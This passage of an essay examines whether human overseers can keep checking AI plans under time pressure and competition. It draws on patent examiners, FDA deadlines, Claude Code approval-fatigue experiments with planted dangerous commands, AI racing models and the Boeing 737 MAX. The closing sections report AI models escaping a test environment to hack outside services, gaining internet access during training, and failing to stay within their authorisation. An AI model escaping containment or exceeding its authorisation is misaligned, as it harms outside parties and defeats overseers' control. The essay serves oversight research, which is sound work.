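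How much the approvers need to understand depends partly on how well the developer contains the model. A paused run is easy to resume if the developer saves the model, but an attack on another company is hard to undo. OpenAI now says frontier models can be trained responsibly only without live internet access. If this containment works, a mistaken decision to continue should do less damage. Teaching the approvers would then be most useful before decisions that give the model more access. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment inside or outside the company. By November, however, OpenAI said it required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release.

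### Automated alignment research

An AI might also do the research needed to make later AI systems safe. Leike argues in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that some alignment taxes matter less for this work, because the AI doing it isn't competing for customers. Suppose the computing for alignment research costs 1 percent as much as developing the next model. If using a safer research AI adds 1,000 percent to the cost of the research, the total is still only 11 percent of the cost of developing the model. Leike warns that this works only if the tax doesn't rise much with each generation, because the costs would compound. If researchers could find a lasting solution, he thinks a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax might be acceptable, provided humanity could raise the money.

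He thinks delay still matters. If alignment research can't keep up with AI's capabilities, developers will have to slow down or pause, and he expects that to be very difficult to coordinate. This is a problem for teaching, because its main drawback is delay.

The developer could reduce the delay by requiring lessons only for the research it intends to use. Suppose an AI runs 1,000 contained experiments, and five of them lead to methods that the developer wants to apply to its next model. If each lesson takes 20 hours, lessons for every experiment would take 20,000 hours, while lessons for the five methods would take 100. Most experiments are easy to abandon, whereas a flawed training method could affect every later model that builds on it. Overseers would still need to understand any experiment that would be dangerous if it escaped containment before it started.

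Leike also thinks developers should share progress in alignment freely. If they did, several companies could use the same lesson, and a company that invested in good teaching would help its rivals oversee their AI rather than give up an advantage. Teaching would still take time at every company, because the overseers at each would have to learn the material themselves.

### Could people check the most important plans?

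By the decision rule, teaching is most worthwhile where the possible loss is greatest. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the dangers of AI, gives a reason to think that teaching will work worst in those cases. The essay is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match or outdo people at most intellectual work. Yudkowsky thinks that whoever first has a safe AGI will need to use it for a *pivotal act*, something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building one that destroys the world. His example is destroying every GPU, the kind of chip used to train AI. He uses it to indicate how powerful the AI would have to be, and doesn't advocate it.

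If people could perform a pivotal act themselves, they wouldn't need the AGI. So the AGI must know something they don't, even if it is only that a certain series of actions will produce the result they want. People therefore can't work out everything those actions will do from what they know. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable" and safe to use once people have checked it. He compares this to showing someone from the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. They could study every part and still not see why the air comes out cold, because it relies on laws of physics they don't know.

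If he is right, *q* falls as *L* rises. Suppose the possible loss is a thousand times larger, at $1 trillion, but *q* is a thousand times smaller, at 0.03 percent. Teaching then prevents the same average loss as before, $3 million, but the lesson probably takes much longer.

Honest and effective teaching would answer part of Yudkowsky's argument. Some of his concern is that the AI might be trying to fool people, which an honest AI would not do. The rest is about what people can work out from their present knowledge, and teaching adds to that knowledge. A thirteenth-century scholar could presumably learn why an expanding gas cools, given a patient teacher and enough time.

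Yudkowsky suggests that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple ideas that work, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He also estimates that five more developers will be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. These figures are rough illustrations, but taken literally they would leave time for six months of study. Elsewhere in the essay, however, he imagines a rival causing disaster only six months after the leader. A plan may also depend on ideas much harder to learn than those in the textbook.

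In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano replied that Yudkowsky is probably wrong about checking, because verifying a solution is much easier than producing one in almost every area of research and development. He also doubts that safety requires a single drastic act. Aligned AI could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as advancing alignment research and demonstrating the risks of unaligned systems. Overseers could then learn the concepts for these contributions one at a time, each building on the last. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* identifies his belief that checking is generally easy as probably the main source of his disagreements with its author, so the dispute extends beyond pivotal acts.

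Christiano compares the effort people need to check a solution with the effort they would need to find it. Even if he is right, whether oversight can keep pace depends on how fast people check solutions relative to how fast the AI finds them. OpenAI's mathematical proofs suggest that people can find checking a solution far easier than discovering it, yet still take far longer to check it than an AI takes to discover it. Plans are harder to judge than proofs because their consequences depend on how the world responds.

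Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, thinks researchers can make progress on this problem before such decisions arise. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in December 2025, he argued that they can already work step by step on overseeing AI more capable than people. For teaching, they could measure *q* on plans that depend on increasingly unfamiliar ideas. If *q* fell only slowly, Yudkowsky's claim would look less likely, at least for the range tested. Shah accepts some risk that methods will stop working when AI becomes powerful enough to take over. Yudkowsky thinks the critical failures will occur at that point, and that there will be no second attempt.

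OpenAI's leaders now share part of Yudkowsky's concern. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if its abilities far exceeded what they could understand. They propose limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers could raise these limits as safety methods become more trusted and people's own abilities grow. Better teaching would be one way to increase those abilities and justify a higher limit.

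## Do approvers keep checking when time is short?

Even a worthwhile lesson protects people only if the overseer still learns from it when other plans are waiting. Some useful evidence comes from US government patent examiners and drug reviewers, who have worked under time pressure for decades.

### Patent examiners

A US patent examiner spends about 19 hours on an average application. She searches for *prior art*, meaning earlier patents and publications, to decide whether the invention is new and not obvious. The law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so she has to grant one unless she can give a reason to refuse.

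Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used patent examiners' promotions to measure what happens when expert approvers get less time. Each promotion cuts an examiner's time per application by roughly 10 to 15 percent. In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, an examiner gets 45.1 hours at grade GS-7 of the federal pay scale but only 23.4 hours at GS-14. They compared each examiner's decisions at different grades, using 1.4 million applications handled by about 9,000 examiners. As the time fell by roughly half, grant rates rose by 9 to 19 percentage points, depending on the method. The overall grant rate was 68 percent, and Frakes and Wasserman estimate that it would fall by about 14 points if everyone had as many hours as a GS-7 examiner.

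The promoted examiners still examined every application, but they did less of the slow work. Their own searches supplied a smaller share of the prior art cited in the patents they granted. They also made fewer obviousness rejections, which take especially long because the examiner has to combine several earlier documents. Owners were generally less likely to renew patents examiners granted after promotion, and later patents were less likely to cite them, which suggests the extra patents were weaker.

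Promotion also reduces supervision. A senior colleague reviews an examiner's decisions up to GS-13, and the last two promotions remove this review in stages. In the analysis that separates promotion from years of experience, grant rates rose by 10.8 points between GS-7 and GS-14. Only 5 of those points came before supervision loosened, although most of the cut in hours did, so the loss of a second reader may explain part of the increase. In a comment to the Patent Office, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) caution that the effects of promotion and experience are hard to separate, especially at the lower grades. But examiners who stayed at GS-14 became slightly stricter, with grant rates about 2 points lower by their fifth or sixth year there than in their first, which doesn't fit a simple story of examiners getting lazier every year.

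Under teach-then-approve oversight, an overseer who runs out of time must leave the plan unapproved. This rule is a safeguard only as long as nobody makes the lesson or the test easier.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Since 1992, the FDA has collected fees from drug makers and promised in return to decide most applications by a deadline. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in *Drug-review deadlines and safety problems* (2008) that drugs approved shortly before the deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA replied that it could not replicate their numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*.

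KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* describes the correction that followed. Carpenter admitted that the study had omitted four or five boxed warnings, the most serious kind on a drug's label, but said that the FDA's records had missed some too. The FDA published its own figures, which also compare 88 deadline approvals with 226 others:

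| Later safety problem | Approved near the deadline | Other drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal or boxed warning, original study | 14% | 3% |
| Withdrawal or boxed warning, corrected study | 15% | 5% |
| Withdrawal, FDA data | 5.7% | 2.7% |
| New boxed warning, FDA data | 11.4% | 8.4% |

The FDA's data show gaps in the same direction, but these could easily be due to chance. If deadlines made no difference, a gap in withdrawals at least this large would still appear about one time in five, and such a gap in boxed warnings about two times in five. But the FDA counted only 11 withdrawals, too few to reliably detect even a doubling of the risk. Even if deadline drugs are riskier, the deadline may not be the cause, because reviewers may take longest over the drugs they doubt most.

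Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found that decisions pile up before deadlines and again linked the time limits to safety problems. Nardinelli, the FDA economist who had answered the 2008 study, challenged that analysis with Schick and Lanthier in *Time Enough for Safety*. The patent study is better evidence than the drug studies that time pressure weakens checking, because it follows the same people through many decisions. The drug studies mainly show how hard it is to prove such an effect when failures are rare and take years to appear.

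Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn wanted the FDA to rely more on staffing and less on deadlines, according to Psychiatric Times. For AI plans awaiting approval, that would mean hiring more overseers instead of limiting how long a lesson can last.

### Approving commands and approving plans

Users of AI agents can usually set their own pace, but they have far more to approve. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked the user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that over time this causes *approval fatigue*, where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users accepted 93 percent of the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97 percent. About half of active command-line users had also written rules that approve some commands in advance, and many of these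 rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who thought they were in an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

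The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. People who click without reading also get through more requests, so part of the decline may come from their making up a larger share of the testers who reached the later requests. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing manual approval with its own automated check. Even so, 13.6 percent is so low that these problems would have to be large to account for it. Anthropic still recommends manual review of high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on.

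Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of single requests. Plan approval is much closer to teach-then-approve oversight than approval of single requests is, so the 39 percent is the most encouraging figure for the rule. People evidently do push back when asked about the direction of the work rather than about one command among hundreds.

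But users may reject a plan for reasons other than danger. They may prefer another approach, or realise on reading the plan that their original request was unclear. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a dangerous plan in place of a dangerous command, so we can't infer from the 39 percent how many harmful plans get through. The rejection rate might also fall if plans arrived as often as commands do now.

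### Watching instead of approving

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses Claude Code sessions of people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5 percent of *turns*, the stretches between Claude starting work and stopping, while more experienced users did so in about 9 percent.

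The rise in automatic approval could mean that people check less as they get used to the tool. Anthropic thinks users instead switch from approving each action beforehand to monitoring the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The extra interruptions support this only weakly. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same data as showing that experienced users grant more freedom without intervening much more often.

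Users corrected Claude or supplied missing technical context in about 32 percent of interruptions, and 17 percent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct Claude or supply missing context in only about three of every hundred turns.

Users might make fewer corrections because there are fewer mistakes to correct. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Users may also have turned on automatic approval because they disliked the default setting. Logs of what users clicked don't show what they noticed, so we can't use them to tell which explanation is right. To find out whether an experienced user who watches catches more than a new user who approves, researchers would need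 to plant errors, as in the experiment with the testers.

If watching does work, it may be a sensible replacement for approval in most programming, because a developer can test the code and throw it away if it is wrong. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise for this reason, and that the same shift may be slower or look different where checking work takes as much expertise as doing it.

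Watching can't replace approval when the harm is irreversible. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8 percent, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. One example is sending an email to a customer. A user who sees the email go out can stop the next one but can't take back the first. Likewise, the grid engineer could stop the crew halfway through demolishing the turbines, but she would not get a working turbine back.

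Speed creates a similar problem even when an action is reversible in principle. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds. The turbine plan cuts off the industrial estate's power within one second, too fast for anyone watching to prevent it.

### Does overseeing wear down the overseer?

The evidence so far concerns attention, which might recover with rest or a lighter workload. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the damage goes further and that "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less its operator practises, and the less prepared the operator is to take over when it fails. In their view, long use of AI agents weakens three things an overseer needs: expertise, an up-to-date picture of what the agent is doing, and the habit of questioning it.

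Studies link sustained use of AI to lost skills, weaker critical thinking and lower vigilance. One study recorded people's brain activity as they wrote essays and found weaker connectivity in those who used a language model. Developers have also described feeling distant from the code they had to review. Much of this evidence comes from people who used AI to do a task rather than people whose job was to approve an agent's plans. Nobody has shown that overseers catch fewer harmful plans after a year in the job, although there is good reason to check.

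Examiners in the patent study had to search the prior art and work out the objections themselves, and they did not get steadily more lenient with experience. This fits the idea that skills fade when people leave the thinking to a machine, and that years of approving things are not enough on their own to cause it.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe how poor oversight could lead to worse oversight. Developers often train AI systems on signs of users' approval. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward confident summaries and simplified plans, which make the next careless approval easier. Similarly, if a developer trained its teaching AI on how quickly overseers passed their tests, the lessons and tests might become easier without anyone deciding to lower the standard.

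Their remedies fall into six groups:

- friction that makes people think, such as recording their own view before they see the AI's
- careful choice of which decisions reach people
- monitoring of how well people are checking
- training, including regular work without AI
- breaks and rotation
- roles that keep overseers independent of anyone who gains from an approval

Teach-then-approve oversight already requires some active judgement. The grid engineer has to predict what the grid will do before she sees the simulator's result, and learning a new concept exercises the judgement that passive approval lets fade. Approvers' judgement might therefore decline less under this rule than under ordinary approval.

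But most of the other remedies use the same scarce hours. If the engineer works without AI one day in five, her time for plans falls from 30 hours a week to 24. Rotation also means teaching the same concepts to more than one engineer.

Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for someone to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise, and that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. This prediction may be right, but the essay-writing study does little to support it.

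They partly accept another objection, that better tools and explanations will solve the problem. They say such tools help, but people rarely study explanations closely and may trust an AI more because it has offered one. No interface can fix an overlong shift either. Of the objections, this one matters most for teaching, which is itself a way of explaining. A test makes it harder to skip the explanation, but the overseer still has to be alert enough to follow it.

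The last objection is that AI will become so well aligned that oversight is unnecessary. The reply is that nobody has demonstrated such alignment, and that training on people's preferences can't guarantee it if the people giving feedback have stopped checking.

### A shorter lesson with the same signature

An organisation under pressure is more likely to shorten the teaching than to abolish it. Someone senior would have to drop a safety rule openly, and perhaps break a legal duty, to abolish it, whereas a manager can shorten it just by deciding that an experienced overseer should need ten hours for a lesson instead of 20. The Patent Office makes a similar assumption each time it promotes an examiner. The assumption will sometimes be correct, so nobody can tell from a lesson's length whether it has been cut too far.

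A shorter test is also easier to pass by luck. Suppose the pass mark is 80 percent and an overseer understands a plan well enough to predict only 60 percent of situations correctly. She has a 17 percent chance of passing a test with ten situations and a 34 percent chance with five. Whichever test she passes, the file will record that she completed the lesson, passed the test and approved the plan.

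Granted patents also look the same, and are equally valid, whether the examiner had 45 hours or 23. To find the difference, Frakes and Wasserman had to obtain staff rosters through freedom-of-information requests and match them to more than a million applications. At the software company that doubled its output, approvals without comments likewise didn't show how carefully reviewers had checked.

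Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors, or *canaries*, to see whether overseers catch them. Anthropic's experiment did this with commands, which are short and plentiful, but plans that need lessons are longer and rarer. An overseer who needs a 20-hour lesson for every plan gets through about 74 a year. If one in twenty is a canary, she sees fewer than four a year, far too few to show whether her checking has declined. By the earlier estimate, it takes about 40 harmful plans per group to detect a fall in the share caught from 60 percent to 30 percent. Eleven overseers would need a year to judge 40 canaries. A large AI company could collect that many results in a few weeks, but a small grid operator might need a decade.

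## Would a developer accept the delay if its rivals did not?

Suppose two firms have built equally good AI systems, and both systems' plans depend on a concept that the overseers don't know. The first firm to deploy wins a market worth 100, and if both take equally long, each has an even chance. An accident would cost each firm 60, whichever of them caused it. The chance of an accident is 2 percent if the winner taught its overseers first and 20 percent if it skipped the lesson. On average, a firm can expect:

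| | Rival teaches | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm teaches** | 48.8 | −12 |
| **Firm skips** | 88 | 38 |

If only one firm skips the teaching, it is sure to win and gets 100 minus an average accident loss of 12. Its rival gets nothing and still bears the accident risk. Skipping is better whatever the rival does, since it gives 88 rather than 48.8 if the rival teaches and 38 rather than −12 if the rival skips. Both firms therefore skip and get 38 each, though they would get 48.8 each if both taught. This is *racing*, which means cutting precautions because a rival who deploys first would take most of the gain. In the earlier decision rule, a firm lost a fixed amount for each day of delay, but here it can lose the whole market in one day.

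A worse accident only partly changes this. Once each firm's loss from an accident exceeds about 278, neither firm does better by skipping while the other teaches, because the extra risk outweighs the 50 it would gain. But a firm that expects its rival to skip will skip too, however bad the accident would be. The rival's system is the one that gets deployed, so teaching would give up 50 and prevent nothing.

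The result also depends on how much of the market the slower firm gets. If the faster firm took 60 percent and the slower one 40 percent, a firm that skipped teaching while its rival taught would get 48, slightly less than the 48.8 it would get if both taught.

A firm that is far enough ahead can teach and still win. If the lesson takes five days and the firm leads by ten days, its expected payoff is 98.8 from teaching and 88 from skipping the lesson. But if a rival that skips has more than about a 10 percent chance of overtaking the firm during the lesson, the firm does better to skip too.

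### How far would teams cut safety?

Firms can also shorten a lesson instead of skipping it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety), and the team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI. With probability *s*, the winner's AI works and is worth 1 to the winner. Otherwise it causes a disaster, worth 0 to everyone.

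The teams' *enmity*, *e*, measures how much they mind losing to each other. It runs from 0 to 1, and a rival's success is worth 1 − *e* to the losers. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who builds the AI as long as it works, and when *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all of them choose the same safety level. A team that lowers *s* by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss balance at

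*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With five teams, full enmity and *µ* at 2, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent.

If teams know everyone's capability, the leader always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams, *e*. At full enmity (*e* = 1), the second team would abandon every precaution to win, so the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. If complete teaching took 100 days and the leader were 30 days ahead of such a rival, it would teach for 30 days and accept a 70 percent chance of disaster. With less enmity, the second team would rather let a careful leader win than take the risk itself, so the leader can be more careful.

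In the remaining case, teams know only their own capability, and the weaker ones cut safety more. With *µ* at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
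| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding more teams usually makes the race more dangerous. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information also makes the race more dangerous in their model. A team that doesn't know its position in the race must set its safety level to suit its average prospects, while a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions. Ignorance is always safest, but knowing every team's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own if enmity is low and capability matters little.

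These percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody can measure *µ* or *e* for real companies and the model assumes that giving up safety always makes a developer faster. But the model explains how precautions can shrink gradually without anyone deciding to drop them. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes the same gradual decline among companies. One company cuts its spending on safety to move up the expected ranking, which gives the others a reason to cut theirs, possibly until winning is barely worthwhile.

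Reducing enmity is one of the few remedies in the model. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model for firms and adds a *windfall clause*, a promise to give away part of any enormous profits. This promise reduces the temptation to cut safety by narrowing the gap between winning and losing.

### Models in which developers slow down

Teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose once, in a single race, but real companies usually compete again. Suppose the two firms from the first example face a long series of identical contests, and each teaches only if the other has never skipped. A firm that skips gets 88 once and 38 in every later contest, instead of 48.8 each time. Skipping is then the better choice only if the firm values each contest less than 78 percent as much as the one before it. If its rival takes one extra contest to notice the skipping, that threshold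 rises to 89 percent, so slow detection makes skipping more tempting.

A firm that can see its rival slow down can slow down too, which reverses the earlier result about information. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. In the model, the firms can race forever only if the risk is low, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to hold a slower pace. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models the usual reason capabilities are hidden, which is a deployment lag. What a firm has developed internally becomes visible to others, and starts to produce profit and risk, only after this lag.

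Teaching would be especially hard for a rival to observe. A competitor can see when a model is released, but not whether the developer's overseers spent 20 hours on a concept or five. Even the developer's own records would reveal little, as the previous section described. The models of competition that support optimism about restraint therefore apply better to visible measures, such as postponing a release, than to teaching. They also assume that rivals will compete again, but in Kokotajlo's scenario of a decisive advantage, the winner of the first race doesn't have to face its rival again.

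A developer's choice also depends on who suffers from an accident. In *To regulate or not* (2019), unsafe developers move faster and avoid the cost of precautions, but each risks a setback that wipes out its own gains. Suppose an accident in the two-firm example hit only the firm that caused it, destroying its prize as well as costing it 60. If its rival taught, a firm would then do better to teach too once the chance of an accident exceeded about 32 percent.

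*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* divides the pressure to race into three parts: impatience, harm that falls on others, and the contest for the prize. In the two-firm example, the contest matters far more than the harm to others. A firm that skips teaching while its rival teaches gains 50 from the contest and loses 10.8 through the added risk of an accident. If it also had to pay for the added risk to its rival, it would still gain 28.4 overall. At these numbers, making firms bear the harm they cause would reduce the incentive to skip teaching but not remove it.

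The same paper reports that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a conclusion close to Armstrong's about the number of competitors. In their model, dividing an industry's fixed resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed.

People may also respond to their position in a race more than to the danger. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether participants in a two-player race chose between safe and unsafe development based on the level of risk, their attitude to risk or the state of the race. As its title indicates, falling behind drove unsafe choices. This fits the version of Armstrong's model in which weaker teams cut safety more. However, players in an idealised game have far less at stake than a company, and they have no board or regulator to answer to. If developers behave similarly, the second-placed firm is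 likely to skip lessons first, and the leader then has to worry that its rival will catch up.

### How competition shortened training for the Boeing 737 MAX

In a well-documented case from aviation, Boeing cut the teaching itself under competitive pressure. It developed the 737 MAX in response to the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of the 737's Airbus rival. The House Transportation Committee's investigation found that "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with the A320neo led Boeing to cut costs and protect the schedule, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. The head of the programme told investigators that one of its mantras was "the value of a day", and senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room.

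The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the fullest official account. Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation of about 600,000 pages of records. The training it describes was for pilots, who don't approve the plane's design, but the commercial reasons for keeping that training short would apply equally to overseers of AI plans.

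Airlines wanted pilots who already flew the 737 NG to move to its successor, the 737 MAX, without simulator training. In December 2011, Boeing signed a contract with Southwest Airlines that promised a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), required that training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191 planes, so the requirement would have cost Boeing at least $200 million, or nearly $400 million if Southwest exercised every option.

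Boeing made avoiding simulator training a design objective. It aimed for at most 16 hours of computer-based training, and the FAA later estimated that the course it approved would take about two hours. In 2013, managers rejected an engineer's request for a computed airspeed indicator to check the measured speed, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have led to simulator training.

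The main threat to the objective was new flight-control software called MCAS. It could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilot, and it relied on one of two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In a November 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes pilots respond within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing shared this result with the FAA, airlines or pilots, and Boeing said no rule required it to.

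In June 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes of their meeting, presenting it as a new function could mean "a greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee whom the FAA had authorised to act on its behalf agreed with the plan.

In March 2016, two senior managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the plane's tail surface at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

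Michael Teal, the programme's chief project engineer, was one of the managers who approved the redesign. He told investigators that he had not known that MCAS depended on a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that the test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. He had relied on his engineers' advice. Teal's role was the closest in this case to that of an overseer under teach-then-approve. A test like the grid engineer's could have required him to predict what would happen if the sensor failed.

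Not every customer wanted less training. In 2017, some foreign airlines asked Boeing about simulator sessions, and its chief technical pilot talked at least one of them out of the sessions. When colleagues suggested that regulators might require simulator training, he wrote that "Boeing will not allow that to happen".

On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. An off-duty pilot recognised the problem and told the crew to cut power to the tail's motor, and they landed safely. The captain didn't record this remedy in the maintenance log. The next day, a different crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before the same plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

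After airlines asked about MCAS, Boeing described it to them in a message on 10 November. It continued to defend leaving MCAS out of the training manual, and proposed that pilots need only read printed material about it. On 10 March 2019, the same kind of sensor failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight and killed another 157 people. Regulators grounded the MAX that month, as Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020) reports.

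Short training was only one cause. The committee also blamed the design, Boeing's lack of openness and weak FAA oversight. Better-trained pilots would still have been flying a plane that one bad sensor could push into a dive. The off-duty pilot's intervention suggests that knowing what to do could save a flight, but given the second crash, it seems that telling airlines about a system isn't enough to prepare their pilots for it.

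Avoiding simulator training turned out to be a disastrous commercial decision. By January 2020, Boeing expected the crisis to cost it more than $18 billion. Counting only the $400 million at stake with Southwest, the shorter training was worth it only if it raised the chance of such a disaster by less than about two percentage points. The commercial benefit was larger than that, because other airlines also valued the saving and Boeing wanted to avoid losing orders to Airbus. But managers saw the $1 million per plane in a contract, while nobody had estimated what a disaster would cost. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020 and required simulator training. Congress passed a law reforming aircraft certification the following month, according to the Senate Commerce Committee.

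### Testing times and conditional promises

AI developers have also shortened checks as competition has grown. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test new models for dangerous capabilities, down from months. Testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had about six months. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, so the amount of checking may have fallen less than the time allowed for it. But automation can't shorten a lesson in the same way, because the overseer still has to learn.

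OpenAI revised its safety framework that month so that it could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it promised to confirm that the risks had changed and to announce the adjustment publicly. It also promised to check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

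In the two-firm example, this resembles a promise to teach unless the rival skips. Such a promise can support restraint, because the rival knows its advantage from skipping won't last. It can also set off the ratchet if each firm thinks the other has already cut back.

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in the version of its safety policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A firm in the two-firm example would reason the same way, since it can teach safely only when its head start exceeds the delay. A promise to pause only with a significant lead gives little protection in a close race, when the temptation to skip lessons is strongest.

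### The pauses of 2026

Later that year, both companies did stop some of their work, although neither did so to teach its overseers:

| Developer | What it stopped | How long | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced 18 August | The Hugging Face attack and early evidence about Astra's hacking ability |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The same |
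| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments and external cybersecurity evaluations | Several weeks for the training environments, announced 31 August | Break-ins by its models during misconfigured tests |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | At most 11 days, ending 1 October | A model in training had gained limited internet access |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Replaced by GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November | The model did not reliably stay within its authorisation |

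The first two followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company used the two weeks to strengthen its research environments, test them against attack and extend its monitoring. Some work on Astra, its next flagship model, stayed on hold longer. Safety and alignment research moved to the new environments first.

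Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued during the pause. A two-week pause in one part of a company probably delays its next model by less than two weeks, because staff can prepare other work in the meantime.

Reports give different dates for the start of the second training pause. Singh's Reuters report, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, dates the incident to 2 September. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* and press coverage at the time give 20 September. The later date makes the pause no longer than 11 days. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how the company strengthened its containment and then used its strongest models to look for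 ways out.

Replacing GPT-6.1 Astra delayed OpenAI's next upgrade by two and a half to seven weeks, depending on when in October the original release would have come. OpenAI apparently remained competitive despite the delay. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, by OpenAI's account, beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI released it days before Anthropic's stock market debut, during what Bloomberg calls a heated battle for business customers.

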